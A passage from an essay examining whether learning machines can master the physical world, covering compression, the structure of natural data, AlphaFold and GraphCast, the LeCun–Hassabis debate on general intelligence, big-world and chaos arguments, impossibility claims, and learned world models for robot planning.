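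A model that predicts data well can also be used to compress it. Suppose a robot has descriptions of 1,000 objects and drops each one, and about half of them break. A plain list of the results takes 1,000 bits. If a model gave each true result a probability of 90%, using the model to encode the results would take −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152, bits per object, for a total of about 152 bits. If the model takes fewer than about 850 bits to write down, the robot has found real order in the results. Neural networks are much larger than that, so to pass this test they have to be compressed too, or the dataset has to be very large.

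Goldblum and colleagues used this method to compress the labels of two standard image collections, and of most of the tables they tried, to well below the size that random labels would need. They also converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks learned patterns that held for new cases, even though neighbouring entries in a table, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph, have no spatial relation.

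Different kinds of real data therefore seem to share enough structure for one type of learner to handle many of them. But people collected and labelled these datasets because they expected to find patterns, so the sample probably makes the world look more orderly than it is. Classifying the rows of a fixed table is also easier than controlling a robot's hand, because each movement of the hand changes what the robot has to deal with next.

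### Why counting possibilities settles little

The number of possible positions explained little of AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi, and photographs are a more extreme example of how little such numbers explain. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, while a million pixels in 256 shades of grey can form 256^1,000,000 different images, or about 10^2,408,240. Yet neural networks could recognise objects in photographs some years before AlphaGo beat a Go champion.

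Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) try to explain this in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* An arbitrary rule for recognising cats would need a separate probability for every possible image, and there are far more possible images than atoms in the universe. A neural network can recognise cats with only thousands or millions of parameters. They call this a "swindle" that replaces exponentiation with multiplication. For images of 1,000,000 pixels with 256 possible values each, the network needs about 256 × 1,000,000 numbers, times a constant, instead of 256^1,000,000.

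Their explanation is that the laws of physics produce only a tiny fraction of all imaginable data, and that neural networks happen to suit much the same fraction. To show how, they write the improbability of some data x as a sum:

−ln p(x) = h + Σ h_i x_i + Σ h_ij x_i x_j + Σ h_ijk x_i x_j x_k + …

Each x_i is one measurement, such as the brightness of a pixel, and each h is a number that a learner has to find. Terms with two measurements describe interactions between pairs, terms with three describe interactions between triples, and so on. In physics the sum usually stops at low order, after terms with two to four factors. Locality removes most of the remaining terms, since things directly affect only what is close to them. Symmetry gives many of the others the same h, because the same law holds in different places and at different times.

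Lin and colleagues give the example of air pressure at a microphone. If 1,000 successive readings interact only in pairs, a learner has to find 501,501 numbers. If each reading interacts only with its neighbours in time, the learner has to find a few thousand. If the interactions are also the same at every moment, it has to find only three.

Their last property is hierarchy. Atoms form molecules, which form cells and then animals, and a picture of a cat also forms in steps. The cat has a colour and a posture, light falls on it, and a camera records it from some angle against some background. Each step is fairly simple, and a network with many layers can undo them one at a time. A deep network can need far fewer neurons than a shallow one. To multiply 20 numbers together, a network with a single layer between input and output needs at least 2^20 neurons, about a million. A deeper network can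 multiply them two at a time, which takes 19 multiplications with four neurons each, or 76 neurons, plus a few to pass numbers along.

A later thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), also treats locality and compositionality (building wholes from parts) as the key principles behind deep learning. But *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that the main issue is how networks find functions that recognise dog-sized objects from pixel-sized inputs, rather than low-order interactions. Lin and colleagues leave this open, since they study whether a small network for a task exists, not whether training will find it.

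Lin and colleagues' own caveats matter even more for robots. Data from a simple process will generally look complicated if an observer misses part of them or sees the underlying quantities only through a complicated transformation. A household robot has both problems, because it sees pixels instead of weights and positions, and a cereal box may be hiding a glass. Simple laws can also take a great deal of computation to apply. The 32 parameters of the standard model of particle physics, Lin and colleagues note, define in principle the probability of every image of a galaxy. Even so, nobody could use those parameters to work out when a milk jug will tip over.

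### Hassabis's conjecture

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he conjectured that any pattern in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. He explains why in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague. Most things in nature, such as the behaviour of a cell, the shape of a mountain or the orbit of a planet, have a stable structure that survived over time, and he thinks this suggests a pattern that a neural network could learn.

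He uses "efficiently" in a sense that allows for a huge amount of computing during training. As with AlphaZero, the trained network then narrows the search enough to make each new problem practical to solve. The answer may be only approximately right, which is often good enough.

Hassabis's argument that what survives is likely to be orderly applies better to some things than to others. Natural selection tends to discard proteins that fold unreliably, and a planet on an unstable orbit eventually leaves it. The way a plate shatters or milk spreads across a table has not gone through any such selection. His argument therefore gives no reason to think these events are learnable, though they may be, because they follow physical laws.

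The word "any" also makes the conjecture stronger than his evidence supports. In the conversation, he suggests more cautiously that "maybe in the limit" a computer could simulate or learn most natural systems. He suspects that some problems are intractable without something like a quantum computer. Encryption might already be a counterexample if human inventions count as part of nature.

### What proteins and weather required

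Hassabis looks for three things when he chooses a problem for AI: an enormous space of possible solutions, a clear objective, and enough data or a simulator that can generate more. Protein folding had all three. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A typical chain could take about 10^300 shapes, yet in nature it folds into the right one within milliseconds. That is too fast for it to have tried them all, so something must guide the folding.

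AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over decades, sometimes spending years on a single one. It also had a clear target. CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, compares predictions with measured structures, and biologists needed an average error of less than the width of an atom. AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy in 2020. DeepMind then used it to predict structures for all 200 million proteins known to science, more than a thousand for every structure in the training data.

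This is strong evidence for structure in nature, but the program did not find all of it on its own. Hassabis says his team built evolutionary and physical constraints into its design. AlphaFold 2 also predicts only what he calls a "static snapshot" of a protein, though proteins move and interact. AlphaFold 3 models interactions between pairs of molecules, but modeling the cascades of interactions in an entire cell remains a distant goal.

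Weather forecasting is another of Hassabis's examples. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, learned from about four decades of global weather records. It predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, then uses each prediction as input for the next until it reaches ten days. It beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested, and needed less than a minute on a single chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that conventional forecast, has also run its own machine-learned model since 2025.

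A storm lasts only a few days, so GraphCast's success extends the case for learnability beyond things that survive, although chaos still limits how far ahead a detailed forecast can be useful. But GraphCast learned partly from equations that people already had, because forecasters had used a physics-based model to turn scattered measurements into the complete record of the past atmosphere on which it trained. Its target was also unambiguous, because anyone can compare a forecast with the weather that follows. Nobody has recorded forty years of activity in kitchens in similar detail, and no instrument can measure whether a family would consider its table clear.

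How predictable nature is also depends on what one tries to predict. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes this point in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but a short formula gives its pressure using almost no information about individual molecules. An aircraft designer may need only lift and drag, not the path of every eddy. Similarly, a household robot needs to predict that a glass will break, but not where each splinter will land.

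### Whether human intelligence is general

AlphaFold and GraphCast each do one kind of job, and LeCun stresses that the models that work well for proteins are specialised. He has made a similar point about people. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025), he said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans only seem general to themselves. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they cannot hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

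Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. A general intelligence, as Hassabis meant it, could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models come close to this. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

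LeCun and three colleagues responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which argues that humans are not general even in Hassabis's sense. Real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems", whatever they could learn with unlimited amounts of both. This is true, but it repeats Chollet's mistake of measuring people against all possible problems. Most of those have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them.

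Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns. By that standard, a robot that could learn in an afternoon to fold laundry better than anyone might rank above one that arrived with a hundred finished skills but learned new ones slowly.

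Learning speed is a suitable measure for an open domain, but a vague one. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility", so they don't settle which tasks beyond human ability count. Learning speed also depends on which tasks the testers choose, how much the system already knows, and how good it has to become. ARC-AGI-3 can measure learning speed only because its designers fixed the tasks and the required skill level, though not the system's prior knowledge.

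Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, and add that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But the theorem gives specialists no advantage, since a specialist also averages 50% over all possible problems. On real problems, a specialist can concentrate on its own task, while a generalist can use what it learns from one task on another. A robot that learns how cloth hangs from handling towels can use that knowledge on curtains.

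They acknowledge that shared structure can help, but warn that training on several tasks can also make a system worse at each. They allow that a broad system might match specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. If so, choosing between one general system and a team of specialists is largely an engineering decision.

Much of the disagreement is over the word "general". In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says he objects only to the word and has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in all domains. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is in some ways a higher standard, since it requires a system that can learn to beat humans at everything they do, including physical work. Neither man thinks today's language models are enough. In January 2026 Hassabis gave AGI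 a 50% chance within the decade and said it might take one or two more breakthroughs (Fortune, 2026).

Hassabis and LeCun disagree about how much of the current technology AGI will use. Hassabis has no doubt that today's large models will form its backbone, while LeCun is working on a different architecture. Their public statements on timing conflict less than their tone suggests. According to The Decoder, Hassabis thought in May 2026 that AGI was possible within five years. LeCun had called forecasts of AGI within a year or two delusional.

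The disagreement about specialists is easier to test for physical tasks. Researchers can train one model on handling towels, dishes and doors together, and a separate model on each, using the same amount of data per task. If the tasks share enough structure, the joint model should do better than the separate models and learn a fourth task faster.

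## Whether the world is too large, too unpredictable or too new

Even if the physical world has learnable patterns, a machine could still fail to master it. The world may contain more than any machine can store, small errors may ruin forecasts within seconds, and new problems may be unlike anything in the training data. A few writers argue that no computer could ever do what people do. Mastery means matching a stated human level, so an objection that applies equally to people cannot show that machines will stay below that level.

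### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. It can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every state, so it has to make sound decisions with a limited understanding. According to a summary by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Javed said in an earlier talk that such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. This limit comes from the agent's capacity, whereas the usual worry about robots is that they have too little data.

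Javed and Sutton think larger computers will not solve the problem, because the world will grow along with them. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out their two reasons. First, more computing power allows finer sensors, whose measurements are harder to simulate. (Smartphone cameras can now produce more data in a week than OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3, according to the thesis.) Second, more computing power puts cleverer agents into the world, and everyone else then has to predict them. A program can simulate a game of Go against a beginner by treating the beginner's moves as roughly random, but to simulate a game against AlphaZero, it would have to model AlphaZero.

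The second reason is better than the first. An agent does not have to predict everything its sensors record, just as MuZero could ignore a flickering background, so a sharper camera doesn't make a table harder to clear. Clever rivals make a market or a war harder to predict, but they matter less in a task like stacking plates.

Javed and Sutton contrast their hypothesis with the view that many real problems have simple solutions that a large enough network can find. The thesis contrasts their hypothesis with a related idea, the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024). Huh and colleagues observed that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, and proposed that the models are converging on the same statistical model of reality. They expect this because the more tasks a model must solve, the fewer functions can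 solve them all, because larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, and because networks tend to favour simple functions. The thesis suggests that, if they are right, an agent trained in an ever richer learned simulator should carry its skills into the real world automatically.

Agreement between models is only indirect evidence for that. Two students who used the same textbook will agree even about its mistakes, and models that agree on what a glass is may still fail to detect that a particular glass is cracked. But a task can have a simple solution even if the world around it is far too large to model. People can clear tables even though their brains are also tiny compared with the world. The world's size therefore rules out perfect decisions for any agent, human or machine, but it gives no reason to think that machines will stop short of the human level.

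### Whether a small agent has to keep learning

Sutton and Javed instead conclude from the world's size that an agent should never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton explains that any agent can only approximate the world very roughly, so its approximation should fit the part of the world it is in now. If a robot can remember only one kitchen's layout and moves to a new home every three months, it must keep learning after the first home or it will look for the forks in the wrong drawer in the second. Even if neither kitchen changes, the world seems to change because the robot encounters only one part at a time.

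Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turn this into mathematics. Let H_t be everything the agent has observed up to time t and U_t be what it has kept in memory. Its capacity c limits how much information the memory can hold about the past:

I(H_t; U_t) ≤ c

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Kumar and colleagues call a world non-stationary for this agent if new observations X go on revealing things about the future that its memory does not contain:

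limsup I(X_{t+1}; X_{t+2:∞} | U_t) > 0

They then split the agent's prediction error into two parts. Forgetting is the loss of useful information the agent once had, and implasticity is the failure to absorb useful information it has just seen. An agent that freezes its memory in this kind of world will always suffer from implasticity. The proof takes two lines because the result is very close to the definition.

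Continuing to learn would not necessarily help the agent, because once its memory is full it must discard old information to store anything new. Kumar and colleagues concede that if every part of the past is equally informative about the future, replacing old information with new gains nothing, and a fixed memory can be as good as any. They say that such environments do not reflect reality. That is plausible for kitchens, where a robot can usually predict tomorrow better from last week than from a job it did three years ago. But this is an assumption, and they do not measure how often it holds.

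Kumar and colleagues suggest that in a big world, an agent's lowest achievable error should keep falling as its capacity, c, grows, in proportion to 1/c^k. If k is 1, an agent with ten times the capacity has a tenth of the error. On the standard benchmarks for continual learning, by contrast, extra capacity soon brings almost no improvement. They took the idea from large language models, whose errors have fallen in this steady way as developers added computing power.

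Critics could object that the limit c is arbitrary, since engineers can always build a larger memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to derive the limit from the fact that an agent is part of its world. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates that fact with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, while Emmy lives inside her environment and has to reason about herself as part of it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known theory of an ideal agent, describes agents like Alexei. Nothing on a chessboard could damage or slow down AlphaZero's network, so it was like Alexei too. A household robot is like Emmy, since its arm can block its camera and its weight can tip the table.

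Lewandowski and colleagues assume an environment made of infinitely many cells. Every cell follows the same rule and responds only to nearby cells, and together the cells can run any computer program. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which black and white squares on an endless grid change colour according to their eight neighbours. An agent is a finite pattern on the grid, with a finite number of internal states. The environment has no such limit, so every agent, however large, has some behaviours it cannot produce. They prove this for any agent in such an environment, and it would apply to a brain as well as to a computer.

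Their claim that an agent does worse if it stops learning needs a further assumption, about what the agent wants. They give it the goal of maximising "interactivity":

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. In the second term, that program can also use the agent's past. A robot that repeats one gesture scores low because its behaviour is simple, and one that twitches at random scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future. A robot scores high only if its behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible interactivity rises with an agent's capacity, and that an agent trying to maximise interactivity is suboptimal if it stops learning.

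The second result is less surprising given how the score is calculated. Nobody can compute K in general, so the working version of the score compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. If the predictor stops learning, the two are identical and the score is zero. A robot rewarded for clearing tables has a different goal, and if some fixed routine clears the table every time, the robot loses nothing when it stops learning, even in an infinite world. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability a thesis, because of its "speculative and philosophical nature".

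Their experiment does not involve an outside world either. The agent observed only its own previous actions and had to keep producing behaviour that it could learn to predict. The usual nonlinear deep networks failed to keep this up, but simpler deep linear networks succeeded, and did better with more layers. This suggests that ordinary networks can lose the ability to keep learning, which would be a serious problem for a robot that needed to, though the experiment doesn't show which robots do.

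People also disagree about what counts as learning. Sutton complains that when a large language model is in use, "the weights never change". But a policy π(a_t | h_t) depends on the whole history, so a network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour based on what it has seen. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games partly by writing notes to itself. Lewandowski and colleagues use two definitions in their proof. In the part on simple automata, an agent has stopped learning only when its entire internal state stops changing, so a model that keeps notes has not stopped. In the part on reinforcement learning, an agent has stopped learning when its parameters stop changing.

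Notes may be enough to record where the forks go, but they are probably a poor way to record how hard to grip a wet glass. Nobody has shown that they would suffice for years of work in changing homes. So when recent experience is the best guide to what comes next, the big world argument counts against machines that stop adapting. It does not count against AI in general, as its proponents agree. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

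### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

A learner that knew every relevant law could still fail to predict what happens next. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. Suppose a forecast begins with a small error δ, and the error ε grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

dε/dt = λε, so ε(t) = δe^{λt}

The constant λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Let Δ be the largest error at which the forecast is still useful. The forecast lasts until time T, when δe^{λT} = Δ. Taking logarithms gives

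T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better instruments reduce δ, but only its logarithm matters. If the first measurement is a thousand times more accurate, the new horizon is

(1/λ) ln(1000Δ/δ) = T + (ln 1000)/λ ≈ T + 6.9/λ

Suppose errors in the angle of a double pendulum, which is one rod swinging from the end of another, double every second. Then λ is about 0.69 per second. If the robot measures the angle to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 10 degrees, its forecast lasts 6.6 seconds. An instrument a thousand times more accurate extends this to 16.6 seconds, and one a million times more accurate to 26.6. A larger neural network or a faster computer would not change λ, because it is a property of the pendulum.

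The formula holds only while errors are small, and λ is an average. The same pendulum is quite predictable when it barely swings. Many useful quantities, such as the pressure of a gas, also remain predictable even when the details are chaotic.

A robot can also limit its prediction error by measuring the system again every τ seconds. Each measurement replaces the accumulated error with a new error δ, which grows only to δe^{λτ} before the next measurement. The robot can track a chaotic system indefinitely if τ is shorter than T. To control the system, the robot also needs motors strong and fast enough to correct the deviations it measures.

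Balancing a stick upright on one's palm shows how much this helps. A small tilt grows exponentially, as small errors do in a chaotic system, although the stick is not chaotic. For a uniform stick of length L, the growth rate is λ = √(3g/2L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is about 3.8 per second for a one-metre broomstick and 9.9 for a 15-centimetre pencil. If a person takes 0.2 seconds to react, the broomstick's tilt roughly doubles in that time and the pencil's grows sevenfold, which is why most people can learn to balance a broomstick but not a pencil. A machine that reacted in 0.01 seconds would let the pencil's tilt grow by only about 10%, so it could beat any human at this task without forecasting even one second ahead.

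Feedback is no use once an agent has lost the chance to act. A robot can't correct its throw after letting go of the glass, and the designers of a space probe may have no way to repair it after launch. Fast thinking doesn't lengthen T either, which weakens MIRI's suggestion that a fast enough mind could replace most physical tests with planning. Such a mind would have to run the test or choose a design that doesn't behave chaotically, as people do when they carry milk in a lidded bottle instead of an open bowl. But chaos limits the forecasts of every agent, including human engineers, and better sensors and quicker reactions reduce its effect.

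### Events of a new kind

Unlike the double pendulum, which is hard to predict but stays the same system, an open domain also produces kinds of situation that the learner has never met. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines this property in terms of a system that produces a series of things, called artifacts, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after studying the series up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable.

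Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnable: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The first condition means that whenever the observer stops studying, some later artifact will be even less predictable. The second means that more study always makes a given future artifact more predictable. A television showing random static fails the first condition, because an observer soon learns all there is to know about static. If someone keeps switching the television between unrelated channels at random, it fails the second, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

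Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both novel and learnable, but a mouse couldn't learn from them and a vastly superior alien would find nothing new in them. Although Go is a closed game, AlphaGo counts as open-ended for human players because during training it kept producing strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from.

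By this definition, novelty is mainly a problem for systems that stop learning. In an open-ended world, a frozen model will always face larger prediction errors later, while one that keeps learning improves its predictions. Under the definition, the frozen model's errors could keep rising forever without exceeding a tolerable level, so a household robot might work for years on what it knew when it left the factory. Limited memory can also make a world unlearnable. Hughes and colleagues point out that someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is can't follow an article on the chain rule. The series then stops being learnable for that reader, which is again a problem of size.

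Hughes and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, argue that superhuman AI must itself be open-ended and that the ingredients for building it are available. They do not present any of this as a reason for pessimism. They doubt that ever larger fixed datasets would be enough, and expect that such a system would need to test its own ideas against evidence and revise them. A source of practice can also be exhausted. One of their examples is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion variations of its tasks, which stopped showing much that was new after about a month, partly because the tasks were not rich enough.

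Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, think the world poses a harder problem. They borrow the term "Knightian uncertainty" from economics, where it means that nobody has any basis for calculating a probability. A card player doesn't know the next card but knows the deck, whereas a player facing Knightian uncertainty doesn't know what games are possible. If the rook started to move like a bishop in the middle of a chess game, a program's learned judgements of positions would become useless, and retraining would take far longer than the game. Samothrakis and colleagues define a game of Knightian uncertainty as one in which the transitions, the rewards, and the sets of actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point.

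They argue that the real world is like this, so statistical learning is unsuitable as the core of an intelligent system. As evidence about the world, they cite insufficient progress in robotics and self-driving cars as of 2024. This is weak evidence, because progress can be slow for many other reasons, including clumsy robot hands and a shortage of data, and it can speed up. They also fitted two standard learning methods to a simple pattern with a wide gap in the training data. The average squared error was about 0.01 outside the gap, but inside it was 0.42 for one method and 0.29 for the other. They think a person would easily have continued the pattern across the gap. The neural network they used had only four layers of 20 units, so we can infer little from its failure about large models that have already learned from a great deal of other data.

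No learner, human or machine, could cope with events that had no connection to the past, but most new things in a kitchen resemble familiar ones in some way. A garlic press may be new to a robot, but it has handles and a hinge, weighs about as much as other metal tools of its size, and needs washing after use. Samothrakis and colleagues partly agree, since they hope abstraction and reasoning will let agents connect a new game to what they already know.

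They also propose a test in which an agent trains on ordinary chess and then faces variants with shuffled pieces or larger boards. After training on those variants, it would have to play poker or backgammon. It would see perhaps five or ten demonstration games of each new kind and would have no simulator to search with. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current models could do well on some tests of this sort, because the benchmark's games also required it to discover unfamiliar rules. But those rules did not change without warning halfway through a level. A fair version would also need a human baseline, since a chess player who had watched ten hands of poker would probably still play poker badly.

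### Dreyfus and the everyday world

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the inference from games to the world more directly. Around 1970, Terry Winograd had written SHRDLU, a program that followed English instructions to move blocks on a simulated table. Researchers hoped to build many such "micro-worlds" and gradually join them. In *From Micro-Worlds to Knowledge Representation* (1979), Dreyfus replied that they would never form the everyday world, because they were not small pieces of it. Even an ordinary chair makes sense only to someone who knows that people get tired, how their bodies bend, and what they do at tables and desks. The researchers had left this background out of the micro-worlds to make them manageable, so joining more of them would not supply it.

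Dreyfus was largely right about programs built from hand-written facts. But today's large models train on huge collections of text and images in which chairs, tired people and desks already appear together, rather than learning one micro-world at a time. They can therefore pick up much of the background that programmers had failed to write down. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart treated neural networks as a more promising approach, but suspected that a network would generalise as people do only if it had something like a human body and human needs. That suspicion is harder to dismiss for physical skills than for conversation.

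Dreyfus's argument applies to AI in particular, but only to AI that people assemble from closed domains. It is also still a good warning about evidence, because an ARC-AGI-3 game is a micro-world in his sense, and no number of such games would include the family's reasons for leaving a jigsaw on the table.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. Such systems take in energy, change their own parts and ways of interacting, and behave differently in different contexts. They say no mathematical model can adequately predict or reproduce this behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a computer can't have human-level intelligence, because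 computers can only run mathematical models.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, answers these arguments in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He thinks they show at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, a much weaker claim than that it is logically impossible. They do not prove that nobody will invent better methods. He adds that a perfect model of human cognition may be unnecessary, and might not even help.

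Rapaport's last point is the most damaging. AlphaZero plays chess better than any grandmaster without modelling a grandmaster's brain, and a machine could likewise clear a table without modelling a waiter's. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the kitchen and the people in it are complex systems too. But people have no exact model of their surroundings either, and they get by with rough predictions and frequent corrections. The atmosphere is also a complex system, and GraphCast makes useful forecasts of it up to ten days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would apply to AI and not to people only if matching human performance required an exact copy of the human brain, and they do not establish that.

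### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof about whether an engineer could produce human thinking by machine learning. They accept that human thinking may be a kind of computation. The imagined engineer has examples of situations paired with human behaviour, and a learning method that must return a program of limited size. In new situations, the program only has to choose human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. The method must also be fast, meaning that its running time may grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as n² or n³, and not exponentially.

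Their proof relates this task to a problem already known to be NP-hard. In that problem, one is given examples from an unknown source and must decide whether some small program predicts the source perfectly or no small program predicts it better than chance, knowing that one of the two is true. The engineer's fast learning method would settle the question, since one could run it and check whether the resulting program beat chance. But a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem would also give fast ways to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one, and almost no expert believes that such methods exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineer's task is intractable, and that claims of imminent human-level AI are false.

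Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) identifies the gap in the argument. The proof needs the learning method to work for any source of examples, including sources that mathematicians construct to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour is one particular source, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show that it is one of the hard ones. Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough for mathematical reasoning, and it would have to account for how each real learning system favours some patterns over others.

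The proof does not depend on the examples coming from humans. If it ruled out learning human behaviour quickly, it would also rule out any fast method for learning to recognise cats in photographs or imitate the moves of chess players, and networks have learned to do both. These successes do not refute the theorem, because it concerns methods that must succeed on every source of examples, much as the no-free-lunch theorem concerns averages over every problem. In that sense it limits all learners, including children. A robot that clears tables needs a method that works on the behaviour of people in kitchens, and the proof leaves open how hard that is.

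## World models that learn how the physical world changes

AlphaZero planned with the exact rules of chess, but nobody can write down exact rules for how objects on a kitchen table behave. MuZero learned a model to use in place of the rules, though it needed an enormous amount of practice in games that always behaved the same way. A household robot would have to learn its model mostly from video, with far less practice of its own. The model would also have to be accurate enough that plans that work in it usually work on the real table.

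### Planning with a learned model

A robot planner from Meta, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues present in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), shows how this can work. An encoder E turns each camera image x_k into a large grid of numbers, z_k = E(x_k), that describes the scene. A predictor P takes these numbers, the arm's present position s_k and a proposed action a_k, and estimates what the numbers will be after the action:

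ẑ_{k+1} = P(a_k; s_k, z_k)

The action is seven numbers that set how far the gripper moves and turns, and how much it opens or closes. Feeding the estimate back into the predictor gives a prediction for two steps ahead, then three, and so on.

The robot's goal is a photograph x_g, for example of a cup standing in the sink. The same encoder turns the photograph into z_g, and the planner looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it:

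minimise ‖P(a_1, …, a_T; s_k, z_k) − z_g‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. The planner draws 800 actions at random, keeps the ones with the best predicted results, and draws the next 800 from around those. After ten rounds, it has compared 8,000 predicted outcomes. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, takes a new picture, and plans again.

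Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on internet video and the predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. They then ran the system, without further training, on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. The arms always reached their target positions when they had nothing to pick up. They moved a cup to a given place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates human operators instead of planning, succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials, respectively.

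Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task. In both, the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, even though it can't place a cup without grasping it. This may be due to chance, or to the extra help the robot received in the longer task, where it had photographs of the intermediate stages as well as of the goal. Because the system has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

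The photograph serves the same purpose as a game's automatic score. This is convenient in a laboratory, where someone can put the cup in its final place and photograph it beforehand. But a family that wanted a robot to clear the table would have to clear it themselves first to take the photograph. Assran and colleagues accept that stating goals in words would be more natural for people.

### Pixels or features

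Unlike the Meta planner, many world models generate pictures of the future. *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a family of models from Nvidia that handle language, images, video, sound and robot actions in a single network. One part of the network reasons step by step, as a language model does, and another generates output by diffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a picture or video remains. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a scene from a written description and keeps generating new frames as the user moves around in it.

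Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2, thinks that drawing every pixel wastes effort on details nobody can predict, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the encoder's numbers instead. During training, the system hides patches of a video and has to predict the numbers that describe them. If x is the video with patches missing, y is the full video and Δ marks the gaps, training reduces

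‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and training does not adjust it directly. Without this precaution, the encoder could end up turning every video into the same numbers, which would be trivially easy to predict but useless.

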